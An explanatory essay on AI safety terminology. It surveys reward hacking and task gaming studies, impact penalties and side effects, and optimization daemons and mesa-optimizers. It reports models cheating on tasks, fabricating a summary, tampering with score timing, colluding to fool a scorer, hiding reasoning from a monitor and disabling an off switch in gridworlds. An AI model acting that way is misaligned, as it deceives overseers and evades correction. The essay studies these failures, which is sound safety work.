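- A customer service model has to send every customer a link for rating it. They measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones.
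- An email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one.
- A sales model can reach its quota only by recording sales that don't count, such as a colleague's.
- A data-entry model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program looks only for an answer in the right format.

In the data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. Every model tested cheated at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 cheated the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated the least.

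They also compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings, where much of the training had taken place, and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach a point where they could cheat.

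The comparison can't show what the models learned in training. They may have earned reward by cheating and kept the habit afterward, as METR supposed. Or the training may have rewarded only honest solutions and still produced a style of reasoning that leads to cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list this among the questions they could not answer.

### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

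*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (March 2026) argues that these possibilities need separate names. It uses "misspecified-reward exploitation" for cases where a model earns high reward during reinforcement learning through a strategy its developers would have preferred not to reward. Identifying such a case requires knowing the reward function used in training as well as the model's behavior.

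"Task gaming" means that a model takes shortcuts or cheats on a task described to it in words. An observer can recognize it from a transcript, regardless of how the model was trained. For example, the model might pass a set of test cases it knows about without doing what the user intended. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the model earns a high training reward without doing what its developers intended.

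The two often occur together. A model does both when it earns reward during training by writing the expected test results into its code. But the post gives cases of each without the other.

| Case | Exploits a training reward | Games a stated task |
|---|---|---|
| A boat circles for points | Yes | No |
| A model learns to flatter because a preference model scores flattery too highly | Yes | No |
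| A model uses the word "genuinely" more than its developers wanted, for the same reason | Yes | No |
| A model learns to disguise its reasoning because a monitor lowers its reward for revealing thoughts | Yes | No |
| A model learns in training to write expected test results into its code | Yes | Yes |
| A model cheats after training on documents about reward hacking | No | Yes |
| A model cheats although the labels in its training were perfect | No | Yes |

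The last two rows rest on experiments that the post cites. The post also repeats a speculation that training with a good reward function can make a model so persistent that it cheats when it can't succeed honestly. It rejects the possible objection that every kind of training has an implicit reward and any bad behavior therefore exploits a faulty one, because the category would then include everything.

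The practical argument for using two names is that the remedies differ. If a faulty reward taught the model to cheat, developers can repair their training tests and scoring programs. If the cheating came from documents or from persistence, better tests may not reduce it. The post suggests working on the model's character instead, so that it puts less weight on appearing successful and admits failure more readily.

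Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to reduce cheating by changing only the prompts. In the tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, they told the models they could skip a task or give up. OpenAI's and xAI's models then cheated much less, but the others cheated about as often as before or slightly more. Forbidding the specific cheat worked better than METR's general request not to cheat, and brought the sales model's cheating rate close to zero. Real users usually can't name the cheat in advance, so this remedy is of limited use to them.

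Task gaming and exploiting a faulty reward also differ in their dangers. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* considers task gaming more of a nuisance than an immediate threat, except in alignment research. A model that cuts corners subtly could do more damage there, because a researcher may find it hard to tell a real improvement from an apparent one. Exploiting a faulty reward can produce anything from an overused adverb to learned deception, and the post considers such deception far more worrying than cheating on tests. It recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward.

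### The case for the broad usage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had objected to the broad usage almost a year earlier. In an April 2025 comment on *steve2152's Shortform* (Byrnes, 2019), a page of short notes he had started years before, he agreed that o3's lying and cheating were bad but was "confused why everyone is calling it 'reward hacking'". He defined the term as getting a high reward through strategies that the people who set up the reward did not want, but the examples came from models in use, where there is no reward. He suggested that OpenAI might even have trained o3 in a way that made cheating impossible and still have pushed it toward a "ruthless consequentialism" that showed up as cheating later.

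Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of tailoring code to particular test cases emerged from reward hacking during training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training might explain o3's behavior. He still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 "reward-hacked by editing the unit tests", because reward hacking was a possible cause of the editing, not the editing itself.

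Rauno Arike proposed a compromise in which "reward hacking" would apply only to reinforcement learning, while "specification gaming" would keep its usual meaning and also cover objectives given in a prompt. Byrnes replied with the example of a customer who writes, "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." If o3 then deletes the tests, he argued, it has violated the specification, which is hardly the same as gaming it. Arike agreed that deleting tests after a plain request to debug was simply a failure to follow instructions. He considered the prompt that forbids cheating a corner case, because its meaning depends on what "cheat" implies.

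Kei, almost certainly the Kei Nishimura-Gasparian who led the 2026 study, gave the main defense of the broad usage. Kei pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both used "reward hacking" for behavior in evaluations, and that it helps to have a term that doesn't depend on whether reinforcement learning was involved. Kei's earlier post had defined reward hacking, without mentioning reward, as a model doing well on the proxy people use to evaluate it but badly on the goal they had in mind. Kei later imagined building a test environment for a friend, in which a model scores highly by doing something Kei never wanted. Kei thought it would be odd to have to ask whether the friend had used the score for training before knowing what to call the behavior.

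That is a strong argument for having a broad term, especially for outside testers, who seldom know what a company rewarded, but a weaker one for putting "reward" in the term. The word suggests a cause that the tester hasn't established, and Byrnes wanted people to state that hypothesis openly "instead of vaguely insinuating it". After the exchange, Kei was more inclined to use "specification gaming" for the broad sense, as the title of the 2026 study does. That term doesn't settle Byrnes's case of the customer who forbids cheating, but it avoids suggesting that rewards in training caused the behavior.

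### Whether cheating models want reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning would generally not produce systems whose main aim is reward itself. When language models began to "reward hack" in large numbers, people asked him whether this proved him wrong. He replied that they were confusing two meanings of the term, both of which he traced to "Concrete Problems". One is finding an unintended way to produce highly rated output. The other is trying to raise the reward for its own sake, which is close to what forum writers had meant by wireheading.

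A model that writes expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to pass. It may be seeking reward, trying to pass the tests, or following a habit that training reinforced. Turner's test is to make the model choose between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting reward. A model that reliably chose the reward across many kinds of task would count as a reward optimizer. Ordinary cases of cheating don't offer that choice, so he thinks they are weak evidence of a model's motives. He considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though, because language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning starts.

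Some evidence comes closer to that older fear. In one of METR's tests, o3 tampered with the time measurements, which let it record any time and so choose its own score. OpenAI has published reasoning in which models speculate in detail about how an environment computes its scores and how to "maximize final reward". Turner's caution applies here too, since "reward" could loosely mean "doing well". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, worked together for days to trick their test's scorer into accepting cheats.

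*Confusion around the term reward hacking* acknowledges that its distinction would nearly disappear for a model that pursues reward. Such a model would treat training itself as a task to cheat on, and might flatter people because it had worked out that flattery scores well. The post says there was no known demonstration of such a model as of March 2026, and it argues against vocabulary that assumes one.

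## Low impact and side effects

An AI agent can do damage without exploiting any flaw in its reward function. A robot rewarded for moving a box may break a vase on the way because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. Research papers usually call this the problem of side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not require. Forum writers had earlier asked how to make a far more powerful AI change the world as little as its task allows, and called this "reduced impact" or "low impact". The usual remedy for both is an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world. People who worked on such penalties disagreed about whether the two names describe the same problem.

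### Low impact as protection against a wrong goal

Stuart Armstrong set out the idea in a 2012 LessWrong post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. He observed that a superintelligent AI's goal would be the most important fact about the future. If the AI wants to cover the universe in smiley faces, for example, it hardly matters who the next US president is. An AI has reduced impact if its goal isn't particularly important to know, because the world with the AI is much like the world without it. Such an AI could have the wrong goal and still leave people time to correct it.

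Armstrong's example is an AI that values each paperclip up to a thousand and gains nothing from any more. This "master" AI's only action is to write the code for a second AI, the "disciple", that will work in an open factory. The code travels along a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The master predicts the future with and without the erasure, and it loses utility in proportion to the difference. Without the limit of a thousand, enough paperclips could outweigh any penalty.

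The difference between a future with the disciple AI and one without it is hard to measure, because the two never match exactly. Armstrong proposed treating futures as equivalent when they agree on a huge number of measurements, including every country's GDP, the volume of sewage in each city and the number of funny cat pictures people view each minute. He admitted that an AI could in theory take over the world while keeping all these figures steady, but he hoped it would decide that making a thousand paperclips wasn't worth the risk.

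One commenter, very probably Yudkowsky, expected the penalty to backfire, calling it "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power". The commenter argued that any action eventually changes the weather, so an AI penalized for moving the world off its original course would have an incentive to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its accidental effects.

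Arbital's *Low impact* explains why people kept trying anyway. A list of forbidden harms would be long and incomplete, and an AI that became more capable could do harm in ways nobody had thought to list. "Have fewer side effects" might be simpler for an AI to learn than "avoid everything people would consider bad". For example, an AI told to paint all cars pink should not use self-replicating machines that keep multiplying after the cars are painted.

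The Arbital page then tries out a definition. The designer picks a policy in which the AI does nothing, and penalizes any other policy by the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of doing nothing. An AI with the task of curing cancer could keep this penalty low in several terrible ways:

- It kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it was.
- It edits its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had done nothing.
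- It treats the weather as already disturbed, since any action disturbs it, and then steers storms wherever it likes.

Some of these failures might not appear in testing. In a simple AI's simple model of the world, most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty steers the AI toward modest plans. A more capable AI may realize that everything it does has some effect on everything else. If the penalty counts how many things an action affects, every action then receives the same maximum penalty, and the AI behaves as if there were no penalty. Arbital reports that critics "mostly shot down" Armstrong's suggestions, but counts them as progress "compared to staring blankly at the problem".

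### The vase in "Concrete Problems"

Amodei and colleagues credit Armstrong's post with informally describing the side-effects problem under the heading "low impact agents". Their own example, a robot that breaks a vase while moving a box, does not require superintelligence. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every accident in advance. An agent that is indifferent to everything outside its task may cause major damage for a tiny gain on that task.

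Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is likely to make things worse. They also expected different tasks to have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might work for the other. They suggested five approaches.

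| Proposal | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Define an impact penalty | Subtract reward for changing the environment | The designer has to choose what to compare the environment with, and how to measure change |
| Learn an impact penalty | Train the penalty on many tasks, separately from the tasks themselves | It helps only if the tasks have similar side effects |
| Penalize influence | Discourage the agent from getting into positions where it could easily do harm | The available measures track precise control better than total impact |
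| Consider other agents | Learn what people want and avoid harming their interests | No practical system could model people well enough |
| Make the agent unsure of its reward | Have it assume that random changes are usually bad | The designer still has to choose a baseline for "change" |

Amodei and colleagues showed how the obvious definitions of impact fail. A robot that loses reward whenever the room differs from its starting state will also resist changes that other people make. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still avoids this, but standing still can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measured change also depends on how the designer describes the room, so a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

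The third proposal would keep a robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it didn't plan to use the water there. One candidate measure is empowerment, roughly the amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalized for empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

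"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, which are rearranged every episode. The reward has no term for the vases. If an agent trained with a penalty for side effects learns to avoid them anyway, the penalty works at least on that scale. Armstrong's paperclip maker was a thought experiment and could not be tested this way.

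### Three ways to measure impact

Later proposals mostly took the first approach and gave the agent a score of the form

task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline.

The designer compares the agent's effects with a baseline situation, and the deviation measures how far the agent has moved the world from that baseline. The number λ sets how much the deviation matters. The three best-known methods differ in these choices.

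| Method | Baseline | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact (Armstrong and Levinstein) | The AI was never turned on | The largest difference in the probability of any combination of measured facts |
| Relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues) | The agent did nothing throughout; in the revised version, it did nothing on its latest step | The average loss in the ability to reach other states |
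| Attainable utility preservation (Turner and colleagues) | The agent does nothing on this step | The total change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals |

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned the ideas of the 2012 post into a paper. Its title page carries the date 2015, and Armstrong (2017) announced it that May in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. The signal that starts the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, so the AI can compare a world in which it is on (*X*) with one in which it is off (not *X*). Each possible world *w* has a list of measurements, *V*, which might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is

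*R* = max over *w* of | P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | not *X*) |.

If some combination of measurements has a 30% chance of occurring with the AI on and a 10% chance with it off, the penalty is at least 0.2. Armstrong and Levinstein thought a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of measurements.

Because the formula compares probabilities, it ignores effects that the AI can't foresee. Suppose an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then changes the result of an extremely close election. The consequence is large, but Armstrong and Levinstein didn't want to count it as high impact, since many trivial events could have swung that election. This answers part of the earlier objection about the weather. But Arbital's page raises the worry that an AI that ignores unforeseeable effects might release poison as long as it didn't know who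 would be hurt.

An AI with a severe enough penalty does nothing, so Armstrong and Levinstein also had to explain how it could be useful. They thought gradually lowering λ was dangerous, because a designer might lower it a million times without any result and the next step might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something terrible. They preferred to make specific exceptions to the penalty. In one example, a laser has to deflect an asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each acts as though the other were switched off. Each AI therefore expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have almost no impact, but the two answers together save the Earth.

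Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's announcement, doubted that the arrangement would help. She argued that if people had a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could use a safe program that only solves equations. If they had no model, the AI would have to work out the physics, and a "correct" coordinate might achieve its result by a route nobody intended.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small grids instead of the whole world. The agent should walk around a vase but still break eggs for an omelette. A ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. With a penalty, the agent still breaks the eggs because the reward for an omelette is larger than the penalty, but it walks around the vase because the gain from a shortcut is smaller.

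Their measure starts from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. State *x* scores 1 if the agent is already there, less the more steps it takes to get there, and 0 if the agent can't reach it. The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder each is to reach than it would have been from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

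In a simplified example, a room has ten possible arrangements, each either reachable or not, and a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, it can never get it out, so six arrangements become unreachable and the penalty is 0.6. If it pushes the box sideways, only one arrangement becomes unreachable and the penalty is 0.1. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the maximum penalty in both cases. It would also have given the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

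*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact by changes in an agent's ability to pursue various goals, rather than its ability to reach states. It treats reward design as a repeated process in which the designer sees a mistake, corrects the reward function and lets the agent continue. This works only if the agent hasn't already wrecked something the corrected goal requires. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even without being told which one that is.

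Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, it estimates *Q*, the total reward it could still earn if it switched to pursuing that goal. The penalty for an action *a* is

sum of | *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(doing nothing) |, divided by the sum of *Q*(doing nothing).

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, on which it could still earn 10, 6 and 4 if it did nothing now. After breaking a vase, it could earn 10, 2 and 3. The changes add up to 5, and dividing by the original total of 20 gives a penalty of 0.25. The penalty is multiplied by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, so the agent would break the vase only to gain more than about 0.17 in task reward.

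Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary reward functions at random. They normally used 30, but in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. This suggests that very different goals depend on many of the same conditions, at least on a small grid. The method still required a careful choice of λ. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode, so the agent lost all its ability to pursue the other goals and received the maximum penalty of λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task.

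### How a bad baseline makes an agent undo its work

Krakovna and colleagues designed grids in which a badly chosen baseline changes what the agent does. In one, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a target square. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt first. If the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

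But that second baseline fails on another grid, where a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In the baseline, the vase breaks. Suppose the agent loses 2 points on every step where the world differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase at once and leaves it safe, it loses 40 points over the 20 steps and ends up with 10.

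The agent can score higher by putting the vase back. If the vase then breaks after five steps, the world matches the baseline again and the penalties stop, so the agent loses only 10 points and finishes with 40. It has done what the designer rewarded, then destroyed the result because it counted as a change. Arbital's cancer-curing AI, which kills people to restore the death rate, does the same thing on a larger scale.

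In the experiment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ and kept the best. Relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline still scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, if the measure accounted for how long it takes to reach a state. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98, so the penalty had caused the accident it was meant to prevent. A version that penalized only permanent losses avoided the problem, because an agent can always put the vase back and so incurs no penalty for removing it.

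The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing since the start. The agent loses 2 points once for taking the vase off the belt, which leaves it with 48. After that, leaving the vase alone counts as doing nothing, so there is no further penalty. The agent would lose another 2 points for putting the vase back, so it has no reason to do it. With this baseline, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested did well on the vase grid.

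A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, disabling the switch greatly increases how well it can achieve that goal. But an agent that does nothing on the first step could still disable the switch on the second, so the measured difference is only 1. Compared with being shut down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards, or 250 at the value they used. To correct this, they simulate several more steps of inaction after each choice before comparing the results.

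The stepwise baseline also depends on inaction being safe. On a winding road, a self-driving car will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car would get no penalty for spilling its passenger's coffee, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A baseline of following the road would fix this, but the designer would then need a different baseline for each kind of task.

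### Are low impact and avoiding side effects the same problem?

In 2017, after a conversation with Krakovna, one forum writer argued that low impact and avoiding side effects were not the same. Both approaches calculate a weighted sum of changes from a baseline, but they weight the changes differently. For example, an AI trying to cure cancer might warm the surface of Venus by one degree. An AI designed to avoid bad side effects should give this little weight, because people would gladly accept slightly different weather on Venus in exchange for a cure. For a low-impact AI, the same warming would be a disaster, because only an immensely powerful system could warm a distant planet, so containment must have failed.

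The same writer also saw a difference in the baselines. A low-impact AI can always reach its baseline by doing nothing. An AI that avoids side effects may instead aim for a world without cancer in which nothing terrible has happened, and it may be unable to achieve that. It then has to choose among imperfect outcomes. It might control everyone's brain to keep the rest of the world close to the ideal, and accept a small penalty for the metal it puts in people's heads.

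This distinction fits the two original examples well, but it doesn't fit the methods that followed. Armstrong wanted to detect an AI that was gaining too much power, while Amodei and colleagues wanted to protect the vase. Krakovna and colleagues say they are addressing side effects, but their agent can always avoid the penalty by doing nothing, and their formula gives every state equal weight, whether or not anyone cares about it. Both features place their method under low impact. Forum usage didn't separate the terms any more strictly, since Arbital defines a low-impact agent as one that tries "to avoid large side effects in general".

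Two participants in another forum discussion distinguished the terms by how much safety would depend on the penalty. According to one's summary of the other's view, "minimizing impact" better described the long-term problem and was meant as a backup in case other safety measures failed. "Concrete Problems" had presented avoiding side effects as a main safety measure for nearer-term systems, and the participant who wrote the summary worried that readers would not work out for themselves how the problem changes with more powerful AI.

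The same participant had found two pages, but both also seemed to treat low impact as a main safety measure, a way to get useful work from an advanced AI before anyone knows how to give it the right goals. The other person replied that the Arbital page was the best account of the long-term view. But that page can be read the same way, and so can Armstrong's 2012 post, in which reduced impact makes a badly chosen goal survivable. The idea of low impact as a backup is therefore a later interpretation that the original term did not imply.

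The long-term view sets a much higher standard of success. In a discussion of *Worrying about the vase whitelisting*, a proposal to penalize every kind of change that isn't on an approved list, one commenter wanted a notion of low impact that "doesn't go wrong even in a very intelligent system". The reply was that this requirement hadn't been obvious beforehand, because so little had been written about impact measures. By the commenter's standard, avoiding breaking a vase in a gridworld proves little, because a small agent has far fewer ways to get around its penalty than an AI that could edit its programmers' minds.

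Experiments on grids can still rule proposals out, which is all Krakovna and colleagues claimed for them. The agent that puts the vase back shows that offsetting, which Arbital had described for a superintelligence, can arise from ordinary trial and error. The researchers called avoiding their list of bad behaviors "a bare minimum" and acknowledged that their exact measure, which compares every pair of states, is impractical for anything more complex than a grid.

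Turner and colleagues tried to bring the two ideas together, writing that their penalty "naturally captures and unifies" avoiding side effects, minimizing change and keeping states reachable. Their strongest reason is that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. A measure that counts only losses would penalize breaking a vase, which reduces what an agent can achieve, but not gaining enough power to warm Venus, which increases it.

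The off-switch tests support this choice. When Krakovna and colleagues used the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled its off switch if they penalized only losses, but not if they penalized gains too. They also noted that penalizing gains makes an agent less able to make changes that people want. The newer name has lasted. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to supervising language-model agents and still describes the original as a method for "side-effect avoidance".

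### Whether an impact measure can ignore human values

Low impact appealed to forum writers because it seemed to avoid the need to tell an AI what people value. The example of an AI told to paint cars pink shows why that need is hard to avoid. People will notice the new color, which is a side effect, but the AI should not interfere with their eyesight to prevent it. A designer could exempt all the consequences of finishing the task, but if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, the exemption would also cover their spread.

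Arbital considers allowing an AI to cause only the typical consequences of its task, a rule that doesn't depend on values. For example, most ways of painting a car lead its owner to notice, and only a few lead to machines that eat the neighbors. But when an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, people want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, not a typical amount. The difference between acceptable and unacceptable consequences may just be that people like some and dislike others. If so, a designer has to describe what people like, and low impact is no longer the simpler problem.

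The research papers had this difficulty too. Armstrong and Levinstein admitted that "we want a low negative impact", not a low impact overall, and that they could not define "negative" in advance. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and pointed out that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

Forum writers considered an AI tasked with making money, which can't succeed without affecting other people. One suggested separating the effects of reaching the goal from all other effects, then having the AI list and score the effects it expected. A skeptic answered that the score would have to favor selling useful gadgets over robbing a bank or running a Ponzi scheme, and did not see how it could do that without containing a full account of what people value. The reply was that the score could be more cautious than such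 an account, for instance by ruling out dangerous plans without having to rank all the acceptable ones.

Krakovna came to agree with much of the skeptics' case. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the researcher Rohin Shah with pointing this out. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where judging the effect requires knowing something about people's preferences. Spilling tap water hardly matters, for instance, but a physically almost identical spill is a serious loss if the water was a sample that someone had spent a year collecting.

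An impact measure could still be useful if people supplied the values themselves. Arbital suggests that an AI could use one to sort a plan's expected effects by size and show the largest to its operators before acting. The measure would only have to identify every large effect, and the operators would decide which ones they wanted.

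## Optimization daemons and mesa-optimizers

Designers use reward functions and impact penalties to tell a system what to pursue, but training selects for behavior, so a system can behave well in training while pursuing an objective of its own. Forum writers called such a system an "optimization daemon" if it arose under heavy optimization pressure. In 2019, "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" introduced the name "mesa-optimizer", with the stated hope that it would replace the older term. The people who introduced "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" had announced no such aim.

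### Daemons before 2019

On December 31, 2003, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" Genes built human brains, yet entire societies no longer have enough children to replace themselves. Dai argued that two safeguards had kept people reproducing. One was built-in desires, which birth control now lets people satisfy without having children. The other was beliefs learned in childhood, such as faith in a God who wants them to be fertile. He thought both were failing because printing and later technologies let ideas that work against the genes spread too quickly.

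Dai expected the designers of a superintelligence to have the same trouble, since it would easily get around any desires they built into it and might find their arguments for being friendly to humans silly. He saw some hope because an AI, unlike a person, would not depend on ideas from others, so people could choose to build just one superintelligence or keep several from discussing philosophy with each other. When Dai reprinted the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, he thought it had aged well except for this last part. He also wrote that it had mostly gone unnoticed and that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

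Arbital's *Optimization daemons* probably dates from that year, according to an old LessWrong wiki entry of the same name. The Arbital page uses "daemon" for the result when "heavy optimization pressure on a system crystallizes it into an optimizer", especially if the new optimizer is powerful or has different goals from the previous system.

In its main example, humans are daemons of natural selection. Natural selection favored DNA that built organisms good at copying that DNA, and eventually the DNA produced brains that could plan. At first the brains' goals led to reproduction, which is why natural selection had favored them. Then people began to share what they knew, their abilities grew very quickly, and their goals no longer reliably led to reproduction.

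Arbital worried that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might produce daemons within itself, as natural selection produced humans. If an AGI worked very hard on improving some internal system, a daemon might "erupt" from that system and take over, wanting to maximize something that once correlated with the amount of available memory. Humans turned out more humane than natural selection, but Arbital warned against expecting the same luck with an AGI's daemons, because high intelligence doesn't imply good goals.

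To prevent this, Arbital wants at least one of four conditions to hold wherever a system is under optimization pressure:

1. The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and people know this reliably.
2. The system is too limited to contain a daemon, however hard anyone optimizes it. Arbital's example is a three-layer neural network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons.
3. The AI understands optimization and daemons well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons.
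4. The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. If it has low impact and a shutdown button, its subagents must also have low impact and obey the same button.

While at MIRI in February 2017, Jessica Taylor wrote two posts on the problem of subagents. In the first, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can develop a design on its own, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for one. The aliens might provide a design for a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots programmed to serve the aliens' values.

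Taylor's toy model shows why the agent might accept that rocket. In the model, a design works only if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns the design into a string that starts with 100 zeros. The agent can easily check whether a design works but has practically no chance of finding a working one by guessing. The aliens know one. The agent would rather have a treacherous rocket that works than no working rocket, so it takes the aliens' design. But the agent is running the simulation, so Taylor thought an ideal agent should be able to learn everything the aliens know and then ignore their advice.

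Twelve days later, in *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, she concluded that this wouldn't always work. She pictured an agent as a tree in which a main goal is divided among subagents, which divide their own goals among further subagents. A goal can become corrupted at any level, creating a daemon. An efficient agent would therefore use part of its resources for an "immune system". A daemon that took over the agent would need one too, much as a cancer that took over a whale would need protection from its own cancers. If each level needed 10% more resources for protection and the increases compounded, an agent with ten levels would need about 2.6 times as many resources.

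An agent whose goal concerned only an idealized computer would have no reason to protect itself against attacks through its real hardware. Taylor also suggested that a general preference for low impact might limit the damage to the outside world.

By May 2018, Christiano was using "daemon" for something closer to the later idea. In *Open question*, he imagines searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past. The search might find a daemon that predicts well only because it has realized that good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it could start making "predictions" that serve its own goals.

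Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. He suspected not, because a daemon has to work out the answer to "Should I predict well?", and a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and go straight to "yes". He wrote that the first and most serious difficulty in proving this was "understanding what we are talking about".

### The 2019 definitions

A year later, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined "mesa-optimizer" and related terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They restated Christiano's conjecture about circuits, replacing "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer", and thanked him first in their acknowledgements. The colleagues included Garrabrant, who had named the four Goodhart mechanisms, and Skalse, who later worked on unhackable proxies.

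A footnote in "Risks from Learned Optimization" explains the change of name. It describes optimization daemons as a "potentially misleading" framework that the researchers "hope to supplant". It says the term came out of discussions about humans and evolution and therefore "carries anthropomorphic connotations". The earlier texts partly support this complaint. Arbital's daemons erupt and take over, and Taylor's aliens smuggle robots onto a rocket, so a reader could easily picture a hostile creature living inside the machine.

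"Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", and Hubinger and colleagues translate the two Greek words as "below" and "above". A meta-optimizer works one level above ordinary training, for example by tuning the training algorithm. A mesa-optimizer is one level below training, because it is a model that the training algorithm produced.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A system's behavior alone doesn't show whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did. Most image classifiers are similar, since training has optimized them but they don't optimize anything themselves.

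The rest of the vocabulary in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is easiest to follow through its example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red.

| Term | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The process that selects the model | The training algorithm |
| Base objective | The criterion it uses to select the model | 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0 |
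| Mesa-optimizer | A learned model that is itself an optimizer | An agent that searches for routes |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion the model uses in its own search | Perhaps 1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0 |
| Outer alignment | The base objective matches what the designers want | Holds if they want the agent to reach doors |
| Inner alignment | The mesa-objective matches the base objective | Fails if the agent is looking for red things |

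Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 mazes, each with a red door. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things can both earn 1,000 points by walking to the door every time, so the rewards don't favor either one. The designers then put the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red chair. An agent that looks for doors goes to the blue door and earns another point, while one that looks for red things finds the chair just as skillfully and earns nothing. The agent might also get lost, but that would be a failure of ability, not alignment.

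Hubinger and colleagues call an agent "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data, and "robustly aligned" if the two agree everywhere. The agent that goes to the red chair is pseudo-aligned, because it learned to seek red in mazes where every door was red. This failure differs from reward hacking, because the reward function correctly rewards reaching doors and the agent scores badly on it. The designers could fix the mistake by adding mazes with doors of other colors, but only if they realized that color might matter.

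The underlying difficulty can be written as two nested choices. Let *B* be the average score on the base objective and *M* the average score on the mesa-objective. The model's parameters, θ, determine *M*, and the model follows whichever policy π scores highest on it:

best θ = argmax *B*(π(θ)), where π(θ) = argmax *M*(π, θ).

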